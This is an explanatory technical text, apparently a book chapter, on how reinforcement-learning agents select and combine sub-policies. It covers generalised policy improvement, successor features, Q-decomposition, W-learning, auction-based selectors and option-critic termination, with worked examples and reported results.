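If the estimates are exact, the combined agent does at least as well as each of its sub-policies from every state, and it can do better than all of them. For example, if one sub-policy drives well in the old town and another on the ring road, the combined agent can follow the first through the old town and then switch to the second. Its expected return is then higher than any of the estimates it compares, because each Qᵢ is the expected return from following only sub-policy *i* from then on.

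With imperfect estimates, the guarantee is weaker. If no estimate is wrong by more than ε, for any sub-policy, state or action, then the combined agent's value satisfies

Q(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

The factor of 2 arises because the agent may overrate a bad action by ε and underrate the best one by ε, and so lose up to 2ε in one decision. If it does this at every step, the discounted loss can total 2ε(1 + γ + γ² + …), or 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the loss can reach 0.2/0.1 = 2, which is twenty times the largest error in any estimate. With γ = 0.99, it can reach 20.

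A loss close to this limit can occur in a simple setting. Suppose a robot is in the middle of a corridor with a locker at each end, and reaching either locker gives a reward of 2.9. From the cell just left of the middle, the robot reaches the left locker on the 5th step and the right locker on the 6th. From the cell just right of the middle, the distances are reversed. The discount factor is 0.9, and every estimate below is wrong by 0.1.

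| Robot's position | Left locker, true value | Left locker, estimate | Right locker, true value | Right locker, estimate | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left of middle | 1.90 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 1.81 | right |
| Right of middle | 1.71 | 1.81 | 1.90 | 1.80 | left |

The robot steps right, switches sub-policies, steps left, and repeats this forever. It earns no reward, although either sub-policy alone would have earned at least 1.71. A call-and-return robot with the same estimates would go to the farther locker and earn only 0.19 less than the better choice would have given. Committing to a sub-policy thus keeps small errors in an agent's estimates from repeatedly reversing its choice.

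This is a worst case that occurs only when the errors fall in the wrong places. Errors of at most ε can't reverse a choice between actions whose values differ by more than 2ε. At the depot, the delivery robot's options differ by 0.62 at a discount of 0.9, so errors of 0.1 wouldn't change its choice there. But ε has to be at least as large as the largest error in any estimate, and a larger library of sub-policies gives the agent more estimates to get wrong.

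Barreto and colleagues point out that the method adds little to ordinary training, because each new policy improves on the last and the older ones are no longer useful. It helps when an agent has several sub-policies with different strengths, or when the reward changes.

### Successor features and the option keyboard

A change of reward makes all the old value estimates wrong at once. Successor features let an agent recompute them without trying out each sub-policy again. The method describes each step by a list of features φ, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

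r = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + …

For each sub-policy, the agent learns ψᵢ(s, a), the expected discounted total of every feature if it takes *a* and then follows sub-policy *i*. These totals obey a Bellman equation with features in place of rewards, so the agent can learn them with the methods it would use for values. The value of the sub-policy under any weights is then

Qᵢ(s, a) = ψᵢ(s, a) · w

which means multiplying each total by its weight and adding up the results.

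In the delivery robot example, the first feature counts parcels left in lockers and the second counts parcels handed over at doors. With a discount of 0.9, the totals at the depot are (0.9, 0) for A and (0, 0.478) for B. The original weights of (6, 10) give the earlier values of 5.40 for A and 4.78 for B. If the company raises the reward for a door delivery to 12, B is worth 0.478 × 12 = 5.74, so the robot should switch to B, and it can work this out before making another delivery. If the robot has to learn the weights, however, an error in one of them affects the value estimates in every state. A robot that learned a door weight of 12 instead of 10 would overrate B by 20% everywhere.

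Re-valuing doesn't create new behaviour, since A and B still drive the routes they learned under the old reward. Barreto and colleagues therefore also bound how far the combined agent can fall short of the best policy for the new reward, assuming that the agent's sub-policies are optimal for earlier ones. The loss is at most

2(φmax × d + ε)/(1 − γ)

where φmax is the largest size of the feature list and d is the distance from the new weights to the nearest old ones. The formula captures the idea that an agent should do well on a task similar to one it has already solved. The number it gives can be too large to be useful. In the delivery example φmax is 1 and d is 2, so the bound is 40 even with perfect estimates, although no delivery is worth more than 12.

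The method did much better in practice than this bound suggests. Barreto and colleagues tested it on a simulated agent that crossed four rooms to a goal while picking up good objects and avoiding bad ones. The rewards for the three classes of object changed every 20,000 steps, creating a new task each time, for 250 tasks in total. The agent's average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing old policies, which earned about twice as much as plain Q-learning. In a second test, a simulated robot arm trained on four target positions also improved on eight others it had never practised.

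The option keyboard, which several of the same researchers proposed in 2019, uses this arithmetic to build new options. Each basic sub-policy corresponds to a key, and the selector plays a "chord" by choosing a list of weights. The weights define a temporary reward, and generalised policy improvement combines the sub-policies into an option that pursues it. For the delivery robot, weights of (1, 1) would mean "deliver to whichever is worth more from here", and (1, −1) would mean "use lockers and stay away from doors". When the option ends, the selector chooses new weights. A handful of sub-policies can give the selector a continuous range of options without being trained further. The keyboard's values only measure success at the temporary reward, so the selector still has to learn which chords earn the real reward.

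### A selector with nothing of its own to learn

A selector may itself be a trained network, but it can also be a fixed formula applied to the sub-policies' value estimates. Rietz, Zuidberg dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *APC-RL*, use such a formula in an agent that learns partly from demonstrations. The agent has several actors. All but one start from a model of demonstrated behaviour, and the remaining actor learns from scratch. Each has its own critic. At every step, the selector picks actor *i* with probability

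pᵢ(s) = exp(Vᵢ(s)/η) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ(s)/η)

where Vᵢ is the estimated value of actor *i* and the sum runs over all the actors. The temperature η controls how strongly the selector favours high values. If the delivery robot used this rule with its correct estimates of 5.40 and 4.78, it would pick A 65% of the time at η = 1 and 99.8% of the time at η = 0.1.

This softmax rule responds gradually to errors. Overrating B by 15%, which reversed the greedy choice, lowers A's share from 65% to 48% at η = 1. At η = 0.1, A's share falls to 27%. Adding the same amount to every estimate changes nothing, as with a greedy choice, but doubling every estimate has the same effect as halving the temperature. In practice, the APC-RL agent estimates each Vᵢ from the critic's rating of a single sampled action. This adds noise, which tends to make the selection probabilities more equal when there are only two actors.

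Rietz and colleagues don't train a selector because it would need extra computation and would have to learn about actors that are still changing, which makes training unstable. They are particularly concerned about primacy bias, an agent's tendency to rely too heavily on its early experience. An actor that starts from demonstrations does better at first, so a trained selector learns to prefer it. The actor that starts from scratch then gets little practice and may never show that it could have become better.

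A fixed formula doesn't remove this problem by itself, because an actor that never acts may have a poor policy and poor value estimates. The agent therefore trains every actor on every step, whichever one was in control, which Rietz and colleagues call reward sharing. Each demonstration-based actor outputs a code that its own model turns into an action. These models are reversible, so the agent can work out which code each actor would have needed to produce the action taken, and train the actor on that code.

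They tested both parts in a car-racing game, using about 30,000 recorded steps from a mediocre human driver. The full agent reached the best scores, around 900, in roughly 30,000 steps of its own, whereas an ordinary actor-critic agent took about 250,000. They then replaced the formula with a trained selector, removed reward sharing, or did both. None of these three versions consistently reached the best scores. In the recorded choices, the trained selector without reward sharing kept using the demonstration-based actor, while the full agent made use of the actor that had started from scratch.

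These results suggest that the formula and reward sharing depend on each other, but they come from three training runs per version in one game, and from one way of training a selector. The formula also has weaknesses. In a maze task with ideal demonstrations, an agent that always relied on them learned faster than APC-RL, which first had to learn values accurate enough to recognise the better actor. Rietz and colleagues expect that if rewards are very rare and all the demonstrations lead to the wrong places, the value estimates may never distinguish good actors from bad ones.

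Although APC-RL uses actor-critic methods, its critics can't be switched off after training, because the selector still needs them to choose between actors.

### Committing or choosing again

The interruption theorem supports choosing often, but the robot in the corridor would have done better to commit. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, clarify this by separating two decisions: whether the agent chooses often or commits when it uses its trained selector, and which of these two ways of acting the selector is trained for.

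The example is a small grid with a blocked centre, leaving one corridor on the left and one on the right. The agent starts on the bottom row, one step from the bottom-right corner, and has to reach the top-left corner. Every step carries a penalty of 1. The selector chooses among subtasks, and each subtask is to reach a cell exactly five steps away. Each bottom corner has a shortcut that works half the time. The left shortcut moves the agent up two cells, and the right one moves it all the way to the top.

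A selector trained to commit to each subtask sends the agent left, with the cell just above the corner as its first subtask. If the shortcut carries the agent past that cell, the agent walks back down to finish the subtask, so the trip takes 12 steps whether or not the shortcut works. If the same selector can choose again at every step, the agent keeps going up when the shortcut works and takes 10 steps instead of 12, for an average of 11. A selector trained to choose at every step sends the agent right. When the shortcut fails, the agent steps out of the corner and back in to try again. This takes 8 steps on average: 1 to reach the corner, 2 for retries and 5 along the top row.

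| Selector trained for | Return when committing | Return when choosing every step |
|---|---|---|
| Committing | −12 | −11 |
| Choosing every step | −14 | −8 |

Changing only the way the agent acts saves one step, and retraining the selector saves three more. Combining the retrained selector with commitment gives the worst result, because after a lucky jump to the top-right corner the agent walks four cells back down to complete its subtask.

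Liu and Jing prove that this order holds, apart from possible ties, when one selector sits above one layer of sub-policies. The proof assumes the sub-policies stay fixed and the selector is optimal for the way of acting it was trained for. In deeper hierarchies, choosing again at every step can be harmful, since a sub-policy in a middle layer may have its own reward. Like the interruption theorem, the result concerns exact values and doesn't rule out the dithering in the corridor.

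To test learned values, they trained agents in a simulated four-room building, using a method that learns the options along with the selector. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal in two versions of the building. In the first, each move had a 1/3 chance of becoming a step to a random neighbouring cell. The second added a 1/3 chance of a jump to a random cell anywhere in the building. The last two columns show agents trained to choose an option at every step, either from the start or only after their options were frozen halfway through training.

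| Building | Options | Trained to commit, committing | Same agent, choosing every step | Trained for choosing every step | Same, with options frozen halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random steps | 4 | 48.8 | 41.8 | 16.5 | 34.0 |
| Random steps | 8 | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 | 18.0 |
| Random jumps | 4 | 138.4 | 110.2 | 72.7 | 104.9 |
| Random jumps | 8 | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 | 69.6 |

Choosing at every step shortened the average trip in all 12 settings that Liu and Jing tried, including these four, and training agents to choose at every step shortened it further. The learned estimates were good enough for frequent choices to help, even though the test agents picked an option at random one time in ten. Some averages vary widely between trained agents, especially with four options. The third column doesn't isolate the effect of a better selector, because those agents also learned different options.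 With only four options, freezing the options removed much of the gain.

Letting the agent choose at every step from the beginning of training worked badly. The selector kept interrupting options, so each option had to learn from experience partly produced by other options. In Liu and Jing's better-performing method, the agent finishes each option before choosing another while it collects experience, but the selector is trained as though it could choose again after one step. Its target for Q(s, o) is r + γ max Q(s′, o′), rather than call-and-return's k-step target. After training, the agent chooses at every step.

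The benefit was less consistent in simulated robots. For a four-legged robot in a randomised navigation task, choosing a new target position at every step raised the success rate from 49% to 72% without retraining. In three other robot tasks, the gain was only two to three percentage points. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the average score rose by less than 1% with two options and by 7% with eight, both small compared with the variation between runs. Chance events give an agent more reasons to change its choice, which may explain the large gain in the randomised task. But an agent can also gain without chance events, by abandoning options that take it out of its way, as in the landmark example.

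## What happens when sub-policies with different rewards compete for control?

A designer can also give each sub-policy its own reward. In a delivery robot, one sub-policy might earn reward for delivering parcels and another for keeping the battery charged. Each then learns only its own part of the problem, which can be much smaller than the whole. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) gives the example of a rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf on a grid of 25 cells. The rabbit, the food and the wolf can be arranged in 25³ = 15,625 ways. A sub-policy for finding food can ignore the wolf, so it has only 25² = 625 states to learn about. A sub-policy for avoiding the wolf can ignore the food and also has 625.

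When sub-policies with different rewards favour different actions, choosing between them is difficult because their values are not in the same units. The selector can add the values together, follow the sub-policy that would lose the most value if ignored, or have the sub-policies bid for control.

### Adding the values

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed adding. Each sub-policy *i* reports its value Qᵢ(s, a) for every action, and the selector takes the action with the highest total:

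action in s = the *a* that maximises Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

If the agent's overall aim is to maximise the sum of the separate rewards, it can add the sub-policies' value estimates to compare actions, provided the estimates all describe the same future behaviour. This works because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Russell and Zimdars showed that the agent learns the best overall policy if each sub-policy uses Sarsa, whereas local Q-learning leads to worse overall behaviour.

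Each Q-learner values an action as if it would control the agent afterwards, even though another sub-policy might. Suppose an agent stands between two goals. One sub-policy gets a reward of 1 for reaching the left goal, and the other gets 1 for reaching the right goal. Reaching either goal ends the episode, and the agent can also stay where it is. The discount factor is 0.9. Each cell below gives the left sub-policy's value plus the right one's.

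| Action | Both learn by Q-learning | Both learn the value of "go left" |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Right | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Stay | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.9 + 0 = 0.9 |

Under Q-learning, each sub-policy assigns staying a value of 0.9, because it could still collect its own reward one step later. The two sub-policies can't both do this, but the selector adds their values anyway and gets 1.8. The agent stays, faces the same choice again, and never moves, so its actual return is 0.

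Sarsa avoids this because every sub-policy learns from the action that the agent actually takes next. If the agent's joint behaviour is to go left, staying for one step only delays the left goal, so staying is worth 0.9 in total and the agent moves. The agent also can't get stuck if its present behaviour is to stay, because it can reach only one goal per episode, so the two true values of staying can't add up to more than 0.9.

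The general reason is a matter of order. When all the sub-policies use the same next action a′, their Sarsa targets add up to

(r₁ + r₂ + …) + γ[Q₁(s′, a′) + Q₂(s′, a′) + …]

which is the ordinary Sarsa target for one agent with the combined reward. Q-learning targets add up to a sum of separate maxima instead, and a sum of maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the sum. The two differ when the sub-policies disagree about the best next action. This overestimate isn't caused by noise, unlike maximisation bias. Each sub-policy's estimate may be exactly right about what it could earn alone.

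### Attractors

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, call a state like the one between the goals an attractor. In an attractor,

maxₐ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) < γ Σᵢ maxₐ Qᵢ(s, a)

The left side is the best total that any available action offers. The right side is the total for wasting a step and then letting every sub-policy take its own best action at once. With two goals worth r₁ and r₂, the agent stays put if γ(r₁ + r₂) is larger than both r₁ and r₂. If the goals are worth the same, it stays at any discount factor above 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, it stays unless one goal is worth at least nine times as much as the other. Breaking ties at random doesn't help, because staying has strictly the highest total.

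An attractor can arise without a "stay" action or goals that end the episode. In another example from the same paper, an agent has a wall to the south and a fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. A step towards any fruit is a step away from the other two, so it scores γ + 2γ³, or 2.36 at a discount of 0.9. Walking into the wall leaves all three fruits two steps away and scores 3γ², or 2.43. The agent therefore walks into the wall forever, even though it could eat every fruit.

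Laroche and colleagues saw the same thing in Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man with 75 possible fruit positions and two ghosts that move at random. They gave each possible fruit its own sub-policy. With local Q-learning and a discount of 0.9, Pac-Boy went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With a discount of 0.4, it played almost perfectly, because distant fruits hardly counted and it went for the nearest one. But with such a short horizon, a fruit ten steps away is worth less than 0.0003, so a little noise in the rewards hides it.

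Laroche and colleagues also tried sub-policies that learn the value of the actions the selector will actually choose, as local Sarsa does. These agents played nearly as well at a discount of 0.9, though they had trouble collecting the last fruits. They also handled noise far better, outperforming the short-horizon agent even when the noise in their own rewards had a hundred times the variance. Laroche and colleagues proved that the method finds the best policy if every sub-policy sees the full state, but this guarantee doesn't cover a sub-policy that sees only its own fruit, which has to predict the selector's choices from partial information.

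Local Q-learning has the advantage that a sub-policy's values don't depend on the other sub-policies. Under Sarsa, adding a sub-policy changes the joint behaviour, so all the others' values become out of date. In *Improving Scalability of Reinforcement Learning by Separation of Concerns*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Romoff (2016) proved that Q-learners trained side by side converge if their dependencies on one another don't form a loop, but they point out that the resulting policy may still be poor.

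### Following the sub-policy with the most to lose

Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, proposed a selector that never adds values. Each sub-policy suggests its own best action aᵢ, along with a weight Wᵢ(s), and the agent takes the action with the largest weight. The weight is an estimate of how much the sub-policy loses when the agent ignores it. After each step, every sub-policy that the agent did not follow updates

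Wᵢ(s) ← Wᵢ(s) + α[(Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) − (rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, b))) − Wᵢ(s)]

where the maximum runs over all actions *b*. The first term in the inner brackets is what the sub-policy predicted for its own suggestion. The second is what it got from the action that the agent took instead. On average, then, W settles at the difference between the sub-policy's values for those two actions.

The sub-policy in control doesn't update its weight. While the agent follows a sub-policy, that sub-policy's predictions match the outcomes on average, so its weight would shrink to zero if it were updated, and control would keep switching between sub-policies.

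Suppose the rabbit has three moves with these values:

| Move | Food sub-policy | Wolf sub-policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the food | 6.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Away from the wolf | 4.5 | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| Round the hedge | 5.7 | 4.8 | 10.5 |

The food sub-policy loses 6.0 − 4.5 = 1.5 if the rabbit flees, and the wolf sub-policy loses 5.0 − 2.0 = 3.0 if the rabbit goes for the food. W-learning therefore makes the rabbit flee. If each sub-policy used its highest value as its weight, the food sub-policy would win by 6.0 to 5.0, even though it would lose less by yielding. Humphrys notes that adjusting the rewards doesn't fix this rule, because a larger reward raises a sub-policy's values in every state, including those where it should yield.

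Adding the values would send the rabbit round the hedge, a compromise that neither sub-policy ranks first. W-learning can't choose this route because it only considers first choices. With two sub-policies and no compromise available, the two rules always agree if they use the same values, since the sub-policy that would lose more if overruled also has the action with the higher total. With more sub-policies, the rules can disagree. If nine sub-policies would each gain 1 from an action and a tenth would lose 8, adding the values selects the action the nine prefer, while W-learning can select the one the tenth prefers.

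The winner can also depend on which sub-policy leads first. In an example from Humphrys, sub-policy 1 loses 3 when sub-policy 2 leads, sub-policy 2 loses 9 when sub-policy 3 leads, and there are no other losses. If sub-policy 2 leads first, sub-policy 1 builds up a weight of 3 and takes over permanently. If sub-policy 3 leads first, sub-policy 2 builds up a weight of 9 and sub-policy 1 can never overtake it. Humphrys gives a sketch proof that the competition in each state always ends.

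W-learning also keeps Q-learning's assumption that the sub-policy will control every later action, so W measures the value a sub-policy loses by giving up control for one step. Suppose two sub-policies seek different goals, each ten steps away in opposite directions, with a discount of 0.9 and an episode that ends at either goal. A sub-policy loses about 0.07 if the agent takes one step the wrong way, but it loses its whole value of 0.39 if the agent goes all the way to the other goal.

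Experiments haven't settled which rule is better. In *Minimize the Worst Unhappiness (revisited)*, Humphrys expected protecting the worst-off sub-policy to work better than collective methods. Simpkins and Isbell report that a later form of W-learning did worse than adding Sarsa values on problems like the rabbit's. In *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Optimisation in Autonomous Systems*, Rosero, Cardozo and Dusparic (2024) used a neural-network version of W-learning to choose among 42 configurations of a web server, with one sub-policy for response time and another for cost. Its average response time was lower than that of a DQN agent trained on the combined reward (0.236 against 0.248), but its cost was higher (0.168 against 0.139). The W-learning figures varied by about 0.12 and 0.14, so these differences could easily be noise.

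### Selling control at auction

In W-learning the weights follow from a fixed formula. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, let each sub-policy learn how much to bid. There is an auction in every state. The winner acts, collects the environment's reward, and then "sells" the next state to the winner of the next auction. Its profit is

r + γ × (highest bid in s′) − (second-highest bid in s)

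The best bid for a sub-policy is the optimal value of activating it, which is the expected return if it acts now and the agent chooses as well as possible afterwards. If every sub-policy bids this amount, the highest bidder is always the right choice.

In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so a sub-policy has no reason to bid more or less than control is worth to it. For the delivery robot at the depot, with a discount of 0.9, control is worth 5.40 to sub-policy A (the locker) and 4.78 to sub-policy B (the door). If both bid those amounts, A wins, pays 4.78 and gains 0.62. Bidding less wouldn't lower A's price, which depends only on B's bid. If B bid 6, it would win but pay 5.40 for something worth 4.78.

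The first two terms of the profit look like a Q-learning target, but they don't assume that the bidder will be in charge next, which was the mistake in the two-goal example. A bidder's income depends on the next winner's bid, whichever sub-policy wins. If the sub-policies share a single reward of 1 for reaching either goal, one that stays put should bid 0.9, and one that moves should bid 1.

The right bids are hard to learn. A winner receives the next auction's highest bid, but the next winner pays only the second-highest, so a sub-policy can overbid without paying more and inflate the apparent value of earlier states. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. To prevent it, they include at least two copies of every sub-policy, which should make the two highest bids equal. In practice the learned bids vary at random, and the version that worked best also paid the previous winner only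 the second-highest bid. In a test where the agent had to walk right along a short chain to a reward of 0.8, agents without copies of their sub-policies failed to find the best policy.

Bids that let the worse sub-policy win can also be stable. Suppose two sub-policies are worth 1 and 2 but bid 100 and 0. The worse one wins and pays nothing, and the better one would have to pay 100 to replace it, so neither gains by changing its bid. Copies of the sub-policies increase competition for the winner during learning, but they don't rule this out, because the same bids would remain stable if every copy bid 0.

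Chang and colleagues also tested the auction on ready-made sub-policies for opening a door, walking to a green goal, and walking to a blue goal. When they moved the reward from the green goal to the blue one, the auction adapted significantly faster than an ordinary trained selector. It also changed fewer of its network weights, which may explain the speed, though Chang and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

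These bidders all earn their money from one environment reward. Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, instead hold auctions between sub-policies with separate rewards. For example, a robot may have requests to feed different cats, each with its own reward. The winner keeps control for a fixed number of steps and, in one version, incurs a penalty of ρ times its bid. A sub-policy's control gain is the value of winning minus the value of losing to the rival whose actions are worst for it. This resembles W, but it covers the whole period of control and accounts for later auctions that the sub-policy may lose.

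Suppose the rabbit's control gains are 3.0 for avoiding the wolf and 1.5 for food, and ρ is 0.5. The food sub-policy would lose by paying for any bid above 3, but the wolf sub-policy can bid 4, pay 2 and still have a net gain of 1. Shabadi and Mallik proved that whenever the bids settle into a stable set without randomisation, the sub-policy with the largest gain wins if its gain exceeds the next largest by more than ρ and the maximum bid is high enough. On a grid version of the cat problem and two Atari games, their agents substantially outperformed single policies trained with PPO.

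### When one reward is ten times larger

Multiplying a sub-policy's reward by ten multiplies all its values by ten. This doesn't change how the sub-policy behaves alone, but it can let it take control from the others. With the food reward ten times larger, the rabbit's totals become 62 for going towards the food, 50 for fleeing and 61.8 for going round the hedge, so adding the values now sends it towards the wolf. W-learning also sends it towards the wolf, because the food sub-policy's loss rises from 1.5 to 15. Even a change of units can have this effect, since recording a robot's battery charge in percent instead of as a fraction multiplies a reward proportional to it by a hundred.

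Humphrys left the weights unscaled on purpose. A designer may want a strong predator-avoider with a penalty of 10 or a weak one with a penalty of 0.1, and rescaling both to the same range would erase that difference. Leaving the weights unscaled is reasonable when one person sets all the rewards, but Simpkins and Isbell considered sub-policies written by different programmers, whose rewards were never meant to be compared.

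Researchers tested the effect of reward scale by multiplying the wolf sub-policy's reward by ten. An agent that added the sub-policies' Sarsa values settled at a lower score than before, while their own method, Arbi-Q, showed no loss. Arbi-Q uses a separate reward for the rabbit's overall success to train a selector, which learns which sub-policy to follow in each state. It uses only each sub-policy's preferred action, so the size of the values doesn't matter. For the same reason, Arbi-Q worked equally well whether its sub-policies used Sarsa or Q-learning.

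A designer using Arbi-Q still has to decide how much food is worth relative to safety and build that decision into the selector's reward. In the experiment, this reward was identical to the score that Simpkins and Isbell used to compare the agents, but a designer may not have such a score. Arbi-Q also can't choose a compromise like the hedge.

Simpkins and Isbell argue that a sacrifice of this kind is unavoidable. They cite a 2006 result by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas, based on Kenneth Arrow's voting theorem. It shows that with three or more actions, no rule can handle every set of sub-policies, respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant alternatives, be unaffected by the scale of any sub-policy's values, and avoid a dictator. Arbi-Q gives up the last condition by making the selector a dictator with its own reward.

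The second-price auction gives a sub-policy no reason to bid more than control is worth to it, but it doesn't correct for differences in reward scale. If a sub-policy's private reward is ten times larger, its honest bid is ten times larger too. Chang and colleagues avoid this problem because all their bids derive from one shared reward. Shabadi and Mallik's auction would favour the sub-policy with the inflated reward, since it rewards the largest control gain. They avoid this by using objectives of the same kind, so that copies of a single trained policy, with the same reward scale, can bid for each cat.

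## Do agents that learn their own sub-policies choose well among them?

A designer can avoid the problem of incomparable rewards by training all the sub-policies on one reward. In option-critic, the best-known method of this kind, the agent learns its options' internal policies, their termination rules and the selector's values together. The designer chooses only the number of options. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced the method as a way to learn options without subgoals, demonstrations or extra rewards. These agents often do better with more options, but detailed tests in 2026 suggest that the extra options mostly made up for a fault in how each option learned.

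### Three updates from one reward

In option-critic, any option can start in any state. After each step, the agent makes three updates:

- The critic corrects its estimate of Q(s, o, a), the value of taking action *a* in state s while option *o* is active, using the one-step target of intra-option learning.
- The option's internal policy shifts towards actions with high estimates.
- The termination rule adjusts β, the probability of stopping, in the new state s′.

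The termination update comes from the earlier formula for the value of arriving in s′ with option *o* still active, which can be rewritten as

Q(s′, o) − β[Q(s′, o) − V(s′)]

The quantity in brackets is the option's advantage. The update makes stopping more likely when the advantage is negative, because a higher β then increases the value, and less likely when it is positive. This is a gradual version of interrupting an option. When the delivery robot met roadworks, switching to the locker was worth 0.51 more than continuing to the door. With a greedy selector, the advantage of continuing is then −0.51, so raising β by 0.1 adds about 0.05 to the robot's expected return from there.

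Bacon and colleagues tested option-critic in FourRooms, a grid of four rooms joined by doorways. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and each move had a one-in-three chance of going to a random neighbouring cell. After 1,000 episodes, the goal moved. On average over 350 runs, option-critic adapted faster than Sarsa or an actor-critic agent without options. Its options were also more likely to end near doorways, although the researchers hadn't marked doorways as useful.

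### Why options shrink to single steps

The termination update favours stopping over continuing. With a greedy selector, V(s′) is the highest option value, so no option can have an advantage above zero. The update raises β, the probability of stopping, when another option looks better, and leaves it unchanged when the current one looks best. If an estimation error briefly makes another option look better, β rises and doesn't fall again when the error is corrected.

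If a selector sometimes picks at random, V(s′) is slightly lower than the best option's value, so that option has a positive advantage. As *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* explains, the update then makes the option run longer. But the effect is weak. If two options differ in value by 1 and the selector picks at random one time in ten, the better option has an advantage of only +0.05, while the worse one has −0.95.

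An agent that only maximises return also has no lasting reason to prefer long options. Klissarov, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks*, point out that single actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process optimally, so options learned this way tend to disappear. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, saw this in Atari games, where the probability of ending an option at each step soon rose to 100%. Such an agent still has several sub-policies, but it chooses among them at every step.

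### Charging for a switch

Harb and colleagues' remedy is a deliberation cost η, a penalty the agent receives each time an option ends. They justify it by assuming that choosing an option takes computation, while following one takes almost none. In the simplest version, the termination update uses Q(s′, o) − V(s′) + η in place of the advantage. The agent then learns to end an option only where a new choice looks better by more than η.

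This margin also protects against small estimation errors. When the robot switched back and forth between two lockers in the corridor, each switch looked better by only 0.01, so a switching penalty of 0.05 would have kept it moving towards one locker. But too large a penalty prevents useful switches. At the roadworks, a penalty of 0.6 would teach the robot to continue to the door and lose 0.51.

The table shows scores for this version in four Atari games, along with scores for DQN, which has no options.

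| Agent | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options, no cost | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| Options, η = 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| Options, η = 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| Options, η = 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |
| DQN | 740 | 6,012 | 401 | 19,950 |

Agents with a switching cost of 0.02 outscored agents without one in every game, but their scores were close to DQN's. In Amidar, where the player moves along a grid of paths, the agent with a switching cost kept the same option for long stretches and switched at intersections. However, the right cost was hard to predict. In another version, which also counted the cost of later switches, the score in Hero ranged from 0 to 19,745 as the cost, η, varied between 0.005 and 0.03.

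A fixed penalty η has less effect when rewards are large. Klissarov, Bacon and colleagues gave simulated robots two options each. The options usually helped, but the gains weren't proportional to η, which they attributed to differences in the size of returns between tasks and during training. They suggested learning the penalty instead.

Their robot experiments also showed that an agent with two options may not choose between them meaningfully. On standard running tasks, the agent used one option only at the start of an episode, to gain momentum. On a track with slippery blocks, it used one option to hop along open track and both to cross a block. Only the agents with options learned to get past the blocks.

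### Learning what a switch costs

Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, base the cost on how much the agent would lose by switching. The target for the learned cost is

max(0, Q(s, o) − the highest Q(s, o′) among the other options)

On a clear road six steps from the door, continuing is worth 7.74 and going to the locker is worth 5.14, so the penalty for abandoning the door is 2.60. At the roadworks, going to the locker is worth more than continuing, so the penalty falls to zero and the robot is free to switch. The penalty also gives the agent a reason to keep running the best option, which ordinary option-critic lacks when its selector is greedy.

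The agent can't learn this cost by maximising its return after costs, because any positive cost lowers that return and the agent would always learn a cost of zero. Ammoura and colleagues therefore train the cost separately to match the gap between the value estimates.

They compared it with fixed costs and with a "flexible" cost that falls the longer an option runs. The table gives averages from their Four Rooms test, which used four options and ten training runs per method.

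| Method | Steps to goal | Steps per option |
|---|---|---|
| No cost | 26.6 | 1.5 |
| Fixed cost, 0.005 | 33.0 | 1.7 |
| Fixed cost, 0.01 | 30.2 | 2.3 |
| Flexible cost | 68.7 | 27.3 |
| Learned cost | 19.1 | 3.0 |

The flexible cost produced by far the longest options and the worst performance, so keeping options running isn't useful in itself. The learned cost gave the shortest trips, although its options lasted only three steps on average.

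In Pinball, the agent steers a ball around obstacles. After the goal moved, agents with the learned cost succeeded in 52% of their first ten episodes, compared with 18% for a fixed cost and 15% for the flexible one. The gaps between the learned cost and no cost in Four Rooms, and between the learned and fixed costs in Pinball, are each just over twice their standard error. The fixed cost may also have been a weak baseline. It was 0.02, while reaching the goal earned 10,000, so it would have been negligible unless training rescaled the rewards.

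Errors in the value estimates also carry over into a cost based on them. If the critic's estimates adjust to the roadworks before the cost does, the old cost of 2.60 still outweighs the 0.51 the robot would gain by switching. Ammoura and colleagues acknowledge this delay, and they haven't shown that the critic and the cost always converge when each is learned from the other.

### What learned termination contributes

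None of these methods explains why adding options to the original option-critic helps. *When Do Options Help?*, a September 2026 preprint by Liu and Jing, returns to FourRooms to investigate this. Their grid has 103 starting cells and a goal in the east doorway. They trained agents with one, two, four or eight options in five versions of the grid with different kinds of random movement. Every condition used the same 350 random seeds, so they could compare matched pairs of agents.

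For their main tests, they froze each trained agent and turned off random actions inside its options, but the selector still picked an option at random one time in ten. They then calculated the exact expected number of steps to the goal, with a limit of 1,000 steps per episode. The test therefore adds no sampling noise, and any uncertainty comes from differences between training runs.

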